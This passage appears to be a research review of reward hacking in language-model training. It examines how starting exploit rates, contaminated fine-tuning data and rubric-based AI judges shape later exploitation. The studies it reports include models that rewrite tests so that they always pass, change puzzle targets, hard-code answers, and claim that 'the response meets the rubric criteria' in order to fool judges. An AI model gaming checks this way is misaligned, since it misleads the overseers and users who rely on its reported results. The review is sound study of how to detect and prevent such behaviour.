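The condition applies only at a given moment, because every quantity in it changes as the policy learns. It shows whether the exploit share is rising or falling, but not the step at which exploits will take over.

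### Starting frequency and task difficulty

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes two sets of experiments that come close to varying the starting rate and the rest of the training setup separately. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps in batches of 128. The reward combined a visible score for doing the task with a hidden bonus for using a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned.

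In one set, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of responses used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Words that started out more common took over sooner, but the effect was weaker than the inverse relationship Lyu and colleagues found. "Forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight" and took 11 steps instead of 18, whereas an inverse relationship would predict about 4. The 50% threshold may explain some of this, because the time to reach it includes the time a word needs to spread. If a word's frequency grows by a constant factor per step, doubling its starting frequency saves a fixed number of steps.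 Prime Intellect found a saving of three to five steps per doubling for starting frequencies above about 1%.

The lowest frequencies are imprecise. All six percentages match whole counts out of 640 responses. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. The words also differed in how well they suited the task. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the stories, shifting the frequencies of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, while "copper" fitted in with almost no such change.

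The other set always rewarded "silver" and used the same prompts, which listed writing rules such as avoiding commas and using exactly five sentences. Only the calculation of the visible score changed.

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule had to pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
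| Any one rule was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The policy and prompts were the same each time, so "silver" should have started at the same frequency, yet onset ranged from step 38 to step 77. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between rewards. When the task is impossible or already solved, responses earn nearly the same visible score, so most of the reward differences that training can learn from come from the bonus. A rule banning the letter "v" made the problem worse even though "silver" contains that letter, apparently because the rule stopped the visible score from rising. The post gives one figure per setting, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

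These results suggest a limit to the protection that a strong warm start can offer. In the earlier calculations, an exploit earned the same full reward as a correct answer, so it gained little once most responses passed. An exploit that earns a bonus on top of the reward for a correct answer is still worth learning after the policy has mastered the task. If the evaluator gives such a bonus, a mild warm start could delay exploitation by helping the policy learn a task it could not otherwise learn, while a stronger one could speed up exploitation by leaving only the bonus to gain.

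### Exploits that help or hinder the task

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the AI judges also added a bonus to the task score. The researchers measured the link between each rewarded feature and success with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. They calculated it from the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation had begun. The tasks came from VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which covers medical questions.

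| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Particular format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

A low odds ratio resembles negative leakage, since learning the task tends to make the feature less common. The resemblance is loose because Moya and colleagues treat correct answers and exploits as separate groups, whereas a response here can succeed at the task and still contain self-praise.

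The size of the bonus also affected when exploitation began, even with the same starting policy. On HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for particular words from step 133 to step 70. The odds ratio in these runs varied between 0.79 and 0.91, with no clear relation to onset. The odds ratio distinguishes self-praise from the other features, but it is too noisy to rank the cases with earlier onset.

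Some exploits also spread slowly because the model has difficulty producing them. The rewarded format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the bonus, while particular words on HealthBench grew from 20% to 60% in 30 steps or fewer. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. An exploit that spreads slowly can pass a low onset threshold early but reach SimHack's 50% threshold late.

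### Predicting the evaluator before exploiting it

A policy can also learn a lot about the evaluator before exploiting it often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model against an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the evaluator would accept it, and what flaw would explain a wrong acceptance. Two other language models graded the answers.

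Scores for judging correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, scores for predicting acceptance at step 47, and scores for explaining the flaw at step 103. Sustained exploitation, defined as exploits in at least 25% of responses at two consecutive checks, began at step 164.

The answers to the three questions helped predict exploitation even when the current rate was low. Among checkpoints where exploits made up less than 5% of responses, the rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low combined scores and 37% for those with high scores. Low-scoring checkpoints that started at 15% to 30% reached only 25% after the same 20 steps.

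In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues took a model that exploited the tests in 40% of its responses and trained it on the complete test suite for 80 steps. The rate fell to 3%, but the model's answers about the evaluator barely changed. When the flawed tests returned, sustained exploitation took 22 steps to develop, compared with 164 for the original model. The remaining 3% may explain some of that speed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of what the model knew. It still shows that a model can have a low rate because earlier training suppressed an exploit without removing the ability to use it.

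Early exploits may also differ in kind from later ones. The model's reasoning treated known exploits as correct solutions 82% of the time at step 40 and 14% at step 200. The research group EleutherAI found a similar shift when it fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on exploits. The model's reasoning contained no exploit-related words in 62.5% of exploits at an early checkpoint and 16.7% at a later one. In the SimHack runs with visible example tests, many of the programs that passed only those tests were at first ordinary wrong programs, but hard-coded answers, initially much rarer, eventually took over. A starting rate that mostly reflects accidental exploits may therefore be a poor predictor of deliberate exploitation.

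The trend over the first few checkpoints might be more informative than the starting rate. EleutherAI estimated the probability of rare exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to one, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. The early estimates were too low by a factor of hundreds to about 100,000, but their slope separated all six cases in which exploitation later exceeded 10% from the ten in which it did not. EleutherAI considers this test too easy, since eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not trained on exploits. The test also used supervised fine-tuning, so the method remains untested in reinforcement learning.

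### What a starting rate can predict

Lyu and colleagues' exposure result comes from comparing patterns within a run, where all patterns shared the same policy, prompts, learning rate and supply of correct answers. SimHack compares recipes that may differ in any of these, so the two results are not directly comparable. Exposure was also a limited guide across recipes in Lyu and colleagues' own runs, because patterns on easy problems failed to spread even with several times the exposure that was enough on hard ones.

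A starting rate is therefore most useful for ranking exploits within one recipe, especially when combined with how often the evaluator accepts each one. It can also help compare separate runs that differ only in which exploit earns a reward, as with Prime Intellect's words. It alone cannot predict whether a fine-tuned policy will reach onset before its base model. Even with identical training settings, fine-tuning also changes the acceptance rate, how exploits relate to correct answers, and which prompts the policy can still learn from, so a warm start that triples the rate of exploits could make onset earlier or later.

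A measured starting rate of zero is not very reassuring either. An exploit that never appears in 640 samples could still have a true rate as high as 0.47%, at 95% confidence. In Prime Intellect's runs, words that started at about 0.3% and 0.5% became dominant within 45 steps.

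## Exploits that pass the filter and return in reinforcement learning

An experiment can show that a warm start causes later exploitation only if it changes the fine-tuning data and keeps everything else the same. Khalifa and colleagues did this with their arithmetic puzzle, Countdown-Code, by running the same reinforcement learning on three versions of one model: one with no fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on samples that had passed the evaluator, and one fine-tuned on those samples with the exploits removed.

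### An evaluator that the model can edit

The model can edit the test file as well as its solution file, which has a blank where the expression belongs. The original test checks that the expression uses every number exactly once, contains only arithmetic, and equals the target. According to the prompt, the model earns a reward only if the test passes and the answer follows the required format.

The proxy reward depends on the returned test, while the true reward depends on the original puzzle. Both checks are short programs, so the researchers could count exploits exactly without asking people or another model to judge them.

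Exploits take two general forms. The model can weaken or replace the test, or change the puzzle into one it can solve. Making the test always pass works on every puzzle and requires no arithmetic.

Khalifa and colleagues let the model edit both the program and its tests because coding agents in real training can sometimes do so. A developer could rule out this exploit by preventing the model from editing the tests. The prompt also asks for the "edited versions" of both files, which makes it easy for the model to think of changing the test.

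### What the filter let through

For fine-tuning data, Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 responses, with reasoning, from a teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 whose returned tests passed. About 1.2% of those, or roughly 187, were exploits, although nobody had asked the teacher to cheat.

The filter accepted 97.5% of the samples, so it multiplied the rate of exploits by only 1/0.975, or about 1.03, by the earlier formula. The study therefore provides evidence about exploits that a filter fails to remove, but very little about how much a filter can amplify them.

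By the same counts, the teacher seems to have exploited the test in nearly a third of the cases where it had no honest solution. It failed outright on 401 puzzles and used an exploit on about 187 others.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the filtered set. They then ran GRPO on the proxy reward, sampling eight responses per prompt, and compared the results with those from running GRPO on the original models.

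### Reinforcement learning with and without the first stage

With reinforcement learning alone, two of the eight models learned to exploit the task. When supervised fine-tuning came first, several of the other six also learned to exploit it within 100 steps. In the worst cases, exploits made up over 96% of responses in the final evaluation.

The paper's abstract calls contamination of about 1% "sufficient" for models to learn reward hacking, but a few models stayed largely resistant.

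EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difference between model families. The group fine-tuned several models on 371 exploits of 13 types and tested them on 13 other types. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to exploit the tests, each succeeding about 35% of the time when the prompt told them to look for exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited the tests in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

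Qwen models were nonetheless among those that exploited Countdown-Code after SFT, possibly because they could reuse an exploit from their training data, whereas EleutherAI tested only new types of exploit. EleutherAI also measured its models right after SFT, without the reinforcement learning that made the behavior common in Countdown-Code.

SFT also changed the form of the exploit. Models that learned to exploit the task through reinforcement learning alone altered the puzzle, while fine-tuned models replaced the test. Khalifa and colleagues give two responses to a puzzle with a target of 57. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, could not reach 57 and changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, also found no solution and rewrote the test so that any answer would pass.

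The shift is good evidence that the models learned the exploit from the demonstrations. If SFT had only made them better at producing valid files, we would not expect them to switch from one exploit to the other.

When exploitation began, the true reward stopped rising in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. GRPO's advantage formula shows why a model might abandon a skill it already has. Suppose honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and exploits are still rare. An attempt that replaces the test always passes, so its average advantage is about 0.8, while an honest attempt's is near zero. Training then favours the exploit even though the policy can solve most of the puzzles.

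### The number of exploits and their share

The 2,000-example sets in Khalifa and colleagues' fixed-size experiment contained 100, 200 or 400 exploits. The original set contained about 187, nearly as many as the middle version, but it had almost eight times as many examples.

The size was fixed, so the number and share of exploits rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. A developer who adds clean data to a contaminated set lowers the share but not the number, and would need to know which one matters. The lowest share tested, 5%, was about four times the natural share, so these runs cannot identify a harmless level of contamination.

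### The same data without the exploits

The clearest evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not exploited the task under direct reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues removed every exploit from the filtered set, then repeated SFT and reinforcement learning.

| Preparation of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Exploitation in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | Did not take hold |
| SFT on samples that passed the test | Took over, and true reward fell |
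| SFT on the same samples without exploits | Near zero throughout |

With the clean set, true reward levelled off at about 0.78. That was higher than in any other condition in this part of the study, including runs that penalised exploits or warned against them during reinforcement learning.

The two fine-tuning sets differed in only about 1.2% of their examples. They were almost the same size and had the same teacher, format and style of reasoning. So in this model, the difference came from the exploits in the data rather than from SFT itself. The order matches the first of the two opposed predictions, that exploits that survive the filter make exploitation start earlier.

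This also compares evaluator-filtered data with true-filtered data, as a fair test requires. The fourth arm, SFT on unfiltered samples, would have added little here because the filter removed so few of them.

### Later experiments with the same task

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the contaminated SFT stage on Qwen3-8B with the original code, settings and data. They wanted a model that would reliably learn to exploit the task so that they could test a remedy. Exploits made up 4.7% of the model's responses after SFT and most of its responses after GRPO on the proxy reward.

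Two of the three runs also collapsed. On a version of the puzzle with no files to edit, the model solved about 60% of problems after SFT but far fewer after GRPO. Ward and colleagues trained newly added parameters at a much higher learning rate than Khalifa and colleagues used, which may partly explain the collapse.

The student's exploit rate of 4.7% is about four times the share of exploits in the fine-tuning data. The student may have learned from the teacher to replace the test when stuck. That could explain the gap, because the student lacked an honest solution on about 40% of puzzles, compared with about 4% for the teacher. The student may also have used some exploits before SFT, but Ward and colleagues give no rate for the original model.

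If this explanation is right, counting exploits in a teacher's data can badly underestimate how often a weaker student will produce them. In contrast, models reproduced the strings that Lyu and colleagues planted no more often than they appeared in the data. But those strings replaced answers regardless of whether the model could solve the problem.

The breakdown by type also fits what is known about which flaw comes first. After SFT, 2.0% of responses replaced the test with one that always passed, 1.6% removed one of its checks, and 0.8% changed the puzzle. A test that always passes can't be rejected, so its exposure (the measure Lyu and colleagues used) depends only on how often the policy writes it. With 1,024 responses per step, the 2.0% rate gives about 20 rewarded exploits per step, the most of any type, and this type became dominant. However, its lead over the second type was small,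 and replacing the whole test is also the simplest option.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used a larger dose of exploits. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 15,000 of o4-mini's solutions, 10% of which were exploits. They instructed the model to return the test file unchanged. SFT alone led to little exploitation, but reinforcement learning afterwards raised the exploitation rate above 96%.

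A KL penalty did not help, and the rate stayed above 96% with coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Damani and colleagues explain that an exploit can reuse much of the wording the fine-tuned model already produces, so the penalty for it is small. A rough calculation supports this. If the fine-tuned model exploits the test 1% of the time, a policy that produced only those exploits would have a KL divergence from the fine-tuned model of log 100, or about 4.6. At a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.046, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. The penalty also measures drift from the contaminated model, so it is smaller for an exploit that SFT has made more common.

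This result is weaker evidence about the cause than it may seem. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target to 175 without any SFT. Damani and colleagues started every reinforcement learning run from the same contaminated checkpoint, so they did not measure how much the model would have exploited the task without those demonstrations.

The digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues has the same gap. They repeated it with a second fine-tuning mixture that contained fewer rejected answers. Exploits rose from 61.2% to 99.5% of accepted responses, and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Moya and colleagues do not attribute this outcome to the starting share, because both mixtures were heavily contaminated and changing the mixture also changed how similar the kinds of answer were to one another.

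These experiments confirm that reinforcement learning after a contaminated first stage can lead to nearly total exploitation. None of them repeats the comparison with clean data, so the causal claim still depends mainly on one model in the original study.

### Transfer to other programming tasks

Khalifa and colleagues also tested three trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on harder problems from LeetCodeDataset. They counted only solutions that passed the visible tests and used an AI monitor to separate cheating from ordinary mistakes. The monitor's agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

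The next table shows their results alongside those of Ward and colleagues, who sorted exploits by type. The two teams calculated their rates differently, so only changes within a row are comparable.

| Study and model | HumanEval, before reinforcement learning | HumanEval, after | LeetCode, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (original model) | 38% | 14% |
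| Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% | 10% |
| Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 3% (after SFT) | 17% | 10% |
| Ward and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 1% (after SFT) | 29% | 63% |

Testing a model only after SFT can miss reward hacking that emerges during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B rarely exploited the HumanEval tests after SFT in both studies, but after reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle, it exploited them many times as often.

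Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general tendency to exploit the evaluator, not just one technique. Their main reason is that the exploit changed again: the models replaced the test on the puzzle, but on HumanEval they often wrote programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests.

Ward and colleagues' results support this only in part. On HumanEval, about nine in ten of their model's exploits replaced the tests with ones that always passed, the technique it had practised. On LeetCode, however, hard-coded answers rose from 9% to 31% of responses, although the model could not have practised them on the puzzle.

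Similar prompt wording may explain much of the transfer. Khalifa and colleagues' HumanEval prompt repeats most of the puzzle's prompt, including the two files and the statement about when the model earns a reward, and Ward and colleagues used a very similar format. Ward and colleagues also tested five formats that differed more from the training prompt, on a model that had learned the exploit during training with their own method. In four of the five, the model's exploit rate stayed within about two percentage points of its level before reinforcement learning. In the fifth, where the model could see the tests but not edit them, it hard-coded answers to LeetCode problems 41% of the time, compared with 12% before. Some of what the model learned was therefore broader than the original exploit, but it usually appeared only when the prompt resembled the training prompt.

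### Models that already exploit the task

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not exploit the task in the clean control, but it did not exploit it under direct reinforcement learning either, so the control does not show that clean SFT protects a model.

The final true reward was 0.78, so the policy still failed on about a fifth of its attempts. Replacing the test would have earned it the full reward each time, so it still had an incentive to exploit. This also suggests that exploitation stayed near zero because the policy almost never wrote an exploit for GRPO to reward. If a model already writes exploits, GRPO could reinforce them, and to prevent that, clean SFT would have to make those exploits much rarer or honest solutions much more reliable.

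A direct test would apply the clean SFT stage to one of the two models that exploited the task unaided, and then run the same reinforcement learning. A remark in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, offers only weak evidence of what the result would be. The developers noticed a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments and found that adding alignment examples before reinforcement learning improved the model's behavior. The evidence is weak because they also removed leaked solutions from the training environments and searched those environments for weaknesses, and because examples meant to teach good conduct differ from ordinary solutions that merely contain no exploits.

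### Exploits from a teacher and from the policy itself

Khalifa and colleagues' result also depends on using samples from a teacher, which supplied an exploit that most of the students rarely or never produced. Ordinary rejection sampling cannot do this.

Suppose a student replaces the test in one response out of 10,000 and the evaluator accepts 20% of its responses. One round of fine-tuning on its own accepted samples, fitted exactly, would raise the exploit rate to 0.05%. Fine-tuning on a teacher's data with 1.2% exploits would raise it to about 1.2%, if the student copied them at the same rate. With 256 responses per step of reinforcement learning, the student would produce an exploit about once every eight steps in the first case and about three times per step in the second.

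The policy's own samples can carry the same risk when exploits are more common. At the same acceptance rate, a policy that exploits the test in 0.24% of its responses would reach 1.2% after one round of filtering.

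## Learning to write for the grader before being graded

A short program can tell whether a Countdown-Code answer is an exploit, but no program can do that for medical advice or scientific explanations, so developers often have an AI judge grade each answer against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. They can also use the rubric before reinforcement learning, by showing it to a stronger teacher model that prepares the student. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this. The student exploited the judge heavily during later reinforcement learning if it had first imitated the teacher's finished answers, but showed little sign of doing so if the teacher had instead guided it as it wrote its own.

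### How a judge turns a rubric into a score

Each criterion j has a weight w_j, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a mistake it should avoid. The judge returns g_j = 1 if it finds that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = Σ w_j g_j / Σ (positive w_j).

For a question about neck pain from leaning over a phone, the HealthBench rubric gives 9 points for direct advice on posture and strain and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It subtracts 5 if the answer doesn't recommend seeking professional help for certain new or worsening symptoms. If these were the only criteria, an answer that gave only posture advice would score (9 − 5)/15, or about 0.27. Adding a sentence on when to see a professional would raise the score to 0.6.

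The judge in *OPD Before RL*, Qwen3-32B, returned only "true" or "false" for each criterion, with no explanation or supporting quotation. An answer that says it includes a full derivation shares many words with a criterion that asks for one, and the procedure did not require the judge to locate the derivation.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a newly satisfied criterion and three stronger judges all rejected it. In about 35% of them, the training judge had treated something missing from the answer as present. In another 21%, it had checked only that the answer was on the right topic. Both errors favour answers that claim to meet the criteria. Cheaper judges often give credit wrongly. Measured against the majority verdict of the stronger judges, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited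 20% of the criteria on science answers, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrongly credited 31%.

The weighted sum has another weakness, because points from easy criteria can make up for a missing essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1.

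### Imitation and on-policy distillation

Wang, Shi and colleagues used student models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and teacher models from the same families with 32 or 70 billion. The teacher had access to the rubric in both arms of the comparison, and the student never did.

In the imitation arm, the teacher wrote four answers to each prompt, and SFT trained the student on all four. The teacher had instructions to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. The main experiment did not filter these answers, so it tests the effect of training on answers written with knowledge of the rubric, not of rejection sampling.

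The other arm used *on-policy distillation*, in which the student learns from its own text:

1. The student writes an answer from the prompt alone.
2. At each position, the teacher receives the prompt, the rubric and the student's text so far, and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word).
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, using the teacher's 256 most likely tokens.
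4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

For a prompt x, a rubric r and a student answer y, training minimises

Σ_t KL( teacher(· | x, r, y_<t) ‖ student(· | x, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the student's text before position t. SFT on a large number of teacher answers minimises the same kind of divergence, but after text the teacher wrote. The arms therefore differ in whose text precedes the token being learned, and in whether the target is one sampled token or a range of probabilities.

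Both arms then trained with GRPO, with Qwen3-32B scoring the responses. Each step used eight responses to each of 512 prompts. GRPO runs that came after imitation were more prone to collapse, so the researchers discarded responses whose probabilities differed too much between the generation software and the training software.

### Claims of compliance after 600 steps

Exploitation appeared on RubricHub Science, a set of scientific and technical questions. One prompt asked for a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a constraint on how close together particles could be. After imitation and 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the student described a derivation without giving one, stated that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks but gave 0.648 to the distilled student,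 which wrote out formulas.

To measure how common this was, the researchers searched for references to the rubric and for claims about an answer's own correctness, structure or length. Qwen3-32B then regraded the flagged responses under stricter instructions, which barred credit for such claims alone and required a supporting quotation for every content criterion it accepted. A further check removed credit when the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

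| At step 600 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

In the imitation arm, the flagged responses' scores fell by about 0.57 on average. Nearly all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the mean to 0.422 before the quotation check. The same model could therefore detect most of these exploits once it had to look for evidence.

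By this point, all eight responses received full marks on 41% of the prompts. On those prompts, the rubric score could not lead GRPO to favour a response with a real derivation over one that only claimed to have one, even if the group contained both.

The regrading covered only flagged responses, so an exploit with different wording would have kept its score in either arm. Imitation led to far more exploitation than distillation did, but no arm started reinforcement learning from the original model, so the comparison doesn't show whether imitation led to more exploitation than having no warm start.

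### A different instruction and a different exploit

The instruction to maximise the score is an obvious possible cause, since it encourages the teacher to write for the judge. Wang, Shi and colleagues examined another imitation run in which the teacher still saw the rubric but was told only to write a complete answer.

The student now learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it listed things an answer should do, such as giving a quantitative example and discussing performance, but did none of them properly, and the judge still gave it 30 points out of 30.

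The researchers flagged responses with at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". After 896 steps of reinforcement learning, this rule flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading cut the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, so 42.6% is not an exact rate of exploitation. It flagged few of the distilled student's responses, and the student's scores again changed little.

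Changing the instruction changed how the model exploited the judge but didn't prevent it. Regrading removed about half of the score in both runs. The flag rate was lower with the new instruction, but the runs used different detection rules and numbers of steps, so the lower rate doesn't show that the new instruction reduced exploitation.

### Exploitation can accompany better answers

Imitation before reinforcement learning still improved most final scores. For the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to held-out questions. Its instructions allowed no credit for unsupported claims and required quotations where possible.

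| Student and test | Reinforcement learning alone | Imitation alone | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench | 0.567 | 0.527 | 0.612 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ResearchQA | 0.667 | 0.540 | 0.743 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RubricHub Science | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench | 0.583 | 0.513 | 0.607 | 0.673 |
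| Qwen2.5-7B, ResearchQA | 0.672 | 0.598 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RubricHub Science | 0.651 | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 0.602 | 0.471 | 0.526 | 0.634 |

Imitation followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone in six of the seven comparisons. The exception was Llama, whose score after imitation was much lower than in any other HealthBench comparison. Longer imitation also led to lower final HealthBench scores for Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

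A developer could take this table as support for imitation as a warm start and the step-600 results as evidence against it. The two results are compatible because the teacher's answers contained real content as well as whatever led to the exploits. A student can gain from that content even if reinforcement learning also amplifies the exploits. The held-out scores also come from a different judge and different questions than the step-600 figures. GPT-4o-mini is independent of the training judge but not especially accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues measured its error rates in ordinary grading, and the stricter instructions should reduce them by an unknown amount.

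### Selecting the best answers made little difference

A separate test came closer to evaluator-filtered fine-tuning. With the rubric in view, the teacher wrote eight answers to each of 4,500 HealthBench prompts, and Qwen3-32B scored them. The researchers then built three training sets of 18,000 answers each, using the four highest-scoring answers per prompt, the four lowest, or four at random. They ran SFT and the same reinforcement learning three times for each set.

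Imitating the highest-scoring answers gave students a small advantage at first, but after 300 steps of reinforcement learning their mean scores were similar to those of students that had imitated the worst answers. Rewriting selected answers to improve them worked better than either, and distillation produced the highest mean score.

The filter was mild, since keeping four answers out of eight can at most double the frequency of any kind of answer, and even the lowest-scoring answers came from a much larger model that could see the rubric. More importantly, the test reported only scores, and two student models with the same score could differ greatly in how much of it came from unsupported claims. The result therefore doesn't show that selection leaves reward hacking unchanged.

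Filtering helped more when it separated success from failure. In *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, Qiao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on simulated household tasks, with 40 steps of preparation and 60 of GRPO. On unfamiliar tasks, success reached 80.3% after plain SFT on a teacher's runs and 87.8% after SFT on runs chosen by rejection sampling. On simulated science tasks, the gain was smaller, from 61.9% to 63.6%.

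Some developers combine rubric filtering with rubric-based reinforcement learning. *RubricHub* (2026), the source of the science questions, describes a recipe in which several models answer each prompt and SFT uses the highest-scoring answer if it exceeds a threshold. The same kind of rubric score then serves as the reward. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and writes long research answers. In one experiment, the model was fine-tuned on its own samples that scored above 0.6 on both rubric coverage and citation precision. This improved the model immediately, but reinforcement learning from the original SFT checkpoint gave better final results, so the final model skipped the extra stage. Like the HealthBench test, this experiment measured only performance.

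### Did the student copy the exploit?

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that some of the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance, that the student learned to make these claims during SFT, and that reinforcement learning then rewarded them. Even rare claims could matter, since each step used 4,096 responses.

The switch from self-praise to outlines fits this explanation, since it followed a change in how the teacher wrote. But the researchers offer the explanation only as a possibility. They did not train a student on the same answers with the claims removed, as Khalifa and colleagues did for test exploits.

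A model can also learn the exploit through reinforcement learning without seeing demonstrations. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, the model began adding phrases such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. Reinforcement learning started directly from Maverick, without first training it to imitate answers written with the rubric in view. When Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a bonus for self-praise, their model took at least 460 steps to exploit it. Training on demonstrations first could make the exploit appear sooner.

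Distillation can also leak hidden information into the student's answers. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) distilled a model from a copy of itself that could see a reference solution. The student began to cite a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. These references became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then fell. According to the researchers, the student can never exactly match the teacher's probabilities, because they depend on information it lacks, so continued training pushes it to guess at that information.

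The teacher in *OPD Before RL* also had information that the student lacked, so the same argument predicts some leakage there. The leakage may have been weaker because a rubric determines less of an answer's wording than a full solution does, but no experiment has compared the two directly. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trained the student only on the final answer, because the teacher could refer to the rubric in its reasoning even when told not to. This improved scores by 2 to 4 percentage points.

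### Learning from someone else's text

Another explanation is that the student learns to continue from different text under each method. A student that imitates a 32-billion-parameter teacher learns to continue from competent work. When it later writes its own answer and can't complete a derivation, it may still produce the headings and closing remarks that normally accompany one. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities apply to the student's own draft, including its gaps, so the student practices continuing from them. This would account for both exploits, since each has the form of a good answer without its content. The explanation is an inference from how the methods work, and the experiment did not isolate this effect.

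The household-task experiment supports part of this account. When a teacher supervised the student's own runs before GRPO, final success on unfamiliar tasks was 96.7%, compared with 87.8% after SFT on the filtered teacher runs. Qiao and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely token as the target at each point, so the advantage didn't depend on matching a full range of probabilities and more likely came from using the student's own text. They again measured task success, not exploitation.

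A policy's performance before reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain such gains. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compared kinds of distillation across 20 benchmarks and found that the policy that was stronger after distillation was not always stronger after reinforcement learning. Neither initial accuracy nor the chance of solving a problem in several attempts fully explained the difference.

Training on the student's own text does not help if the teacher has poor preferences. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points with a teacher that favoured correct, shorter responses, while a student whose teacher favoured overlong, repetitive responses learned to produce them. In effect, the teacher is also an evaluator, and the student can learn to exploit its flaws during distillation, before the rubric judge scores anything.

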